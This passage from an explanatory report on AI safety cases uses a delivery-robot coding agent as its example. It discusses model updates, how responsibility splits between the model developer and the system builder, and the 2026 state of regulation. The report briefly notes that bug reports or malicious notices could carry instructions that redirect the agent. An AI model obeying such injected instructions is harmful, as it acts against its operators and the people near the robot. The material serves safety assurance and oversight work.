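| C. Almost no dangerous changes reach a robot | The 1,500 clean repairs came from the old model, so they no longer support the claim | Weaker, because a report could contain instructions to the agent |

If the agent makes 50 repairs a day, collecting the 1,500 needed for Claim C takes a month. If the supplier also updates the model every month, the company will never have enough evidence about the version it is using. It can ask the supplier to keep the old version available, or it can rely less on the model's record and more on checks that don't depend on that record, such as running every change in a simulator. Adding the bug-report tool makes a claim false immediately and replacing the model does not, though adding the tool may look like a much smaller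 change.

Lee and colleagues describe earlier work by Cârlan and colleagues on "dynamic" safety cases, which link claims to live measurements called safety performance indicators. The delivery company could track how many of the agent's changes its engineers reject and suspend the agent if the number jumps. A falling number could mean that the model has improved or that the engineers have stopped reading carefully, so the company should keep planting faults.

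### Who has to show what

The model's developer and the company that builds a system around it know different things, and neither can write the whole case alone.

| Part of the case | Model developer | System builder |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Knows the data and rewards | Usually has to rely on the developer's account |
| Dangerous abilities | Can test the model without safeguards and with fine-tuning | Checks whether its own tools make an ability easier to use |
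| Hazards | Can't list them for every product | Knows the robot, the streets and the customers |
| Permissions and monitors | Protects its own service | Sets and tests those around the robot |
| Updates | Announces changes and keeps old versions available | Repeats the tests that a change affects |

The developer's published documents mostly address different risks from the ones the builder has to assess. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers catastrophic risks as California law defines them and systemic risks under the EU AI Act. These include hacking, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks (OpenAI, 2026). A delivery company can't learn from the framework how often the model fails to notice a child behind a parked car.

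A safety case can have gaps where each company assumes that the other has done the work. The robot's builder might assume that the developer has made the model resistant to malicious notices, while the developer assumes that the builder will restrict what the robot can do after reading one. The safety case should include each assumption as a claim, with evidence and the name of the company responsible for it. The contract also has to give the builder the information it needs to maintain the case, such as notice of updates and reports of serious faults.

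Lee and colleagues propose tools for the same problem. One would help developers and system owners build cases, another would let government bodies or accredited outsiders check them, and a registry would store the approved versions so that auditors could trace later changes.

### Practice in December 2026

OpenAI has taken some steps towards adopting safety cases. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The paper's first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and investigations of misaligned behaviour. Applying them during training answers part of the York criticism. But OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or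 nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity. In November, OpenAI set out separate safeguards for research, internal use and release, with a review before a model moves to the next stage.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also from November, describes a pilot in which the outside organizations Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. They work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, under rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. These assessors could be the outside challengers that Barrett and colleagues recommend, although OpenAI set up the arrangement itself and no regulator oversees it.

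In October, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warned that progress had outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk, and that risks now appear earlier, during model development. The institute proposes to work with developers on the technical controls it considers most urgent. These could later become formal standards, but the institute does not want to make them compulsory.

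The institute has no legal power to make companies share their models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) explain in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. In September, the White House asked frontier developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them, and the institute regained access only after 17 days. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of safety evidence before release, of independent checks on companies' claims, and of any power to halt deployment. The committee of MPs suggests that Britain may need a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm.

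The EU and three American states impose legal duties, but none of them requires a full safety case. The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days and protection for whistleblowers. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while government bodies check their claims. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law takes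 effect at the start of 2027, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that it is the first state law to require annual independent audits, beginning in 2028. These duties apply to the model's developer, so the obligations of a company that only builds the model into a delivery robot come from other laws.
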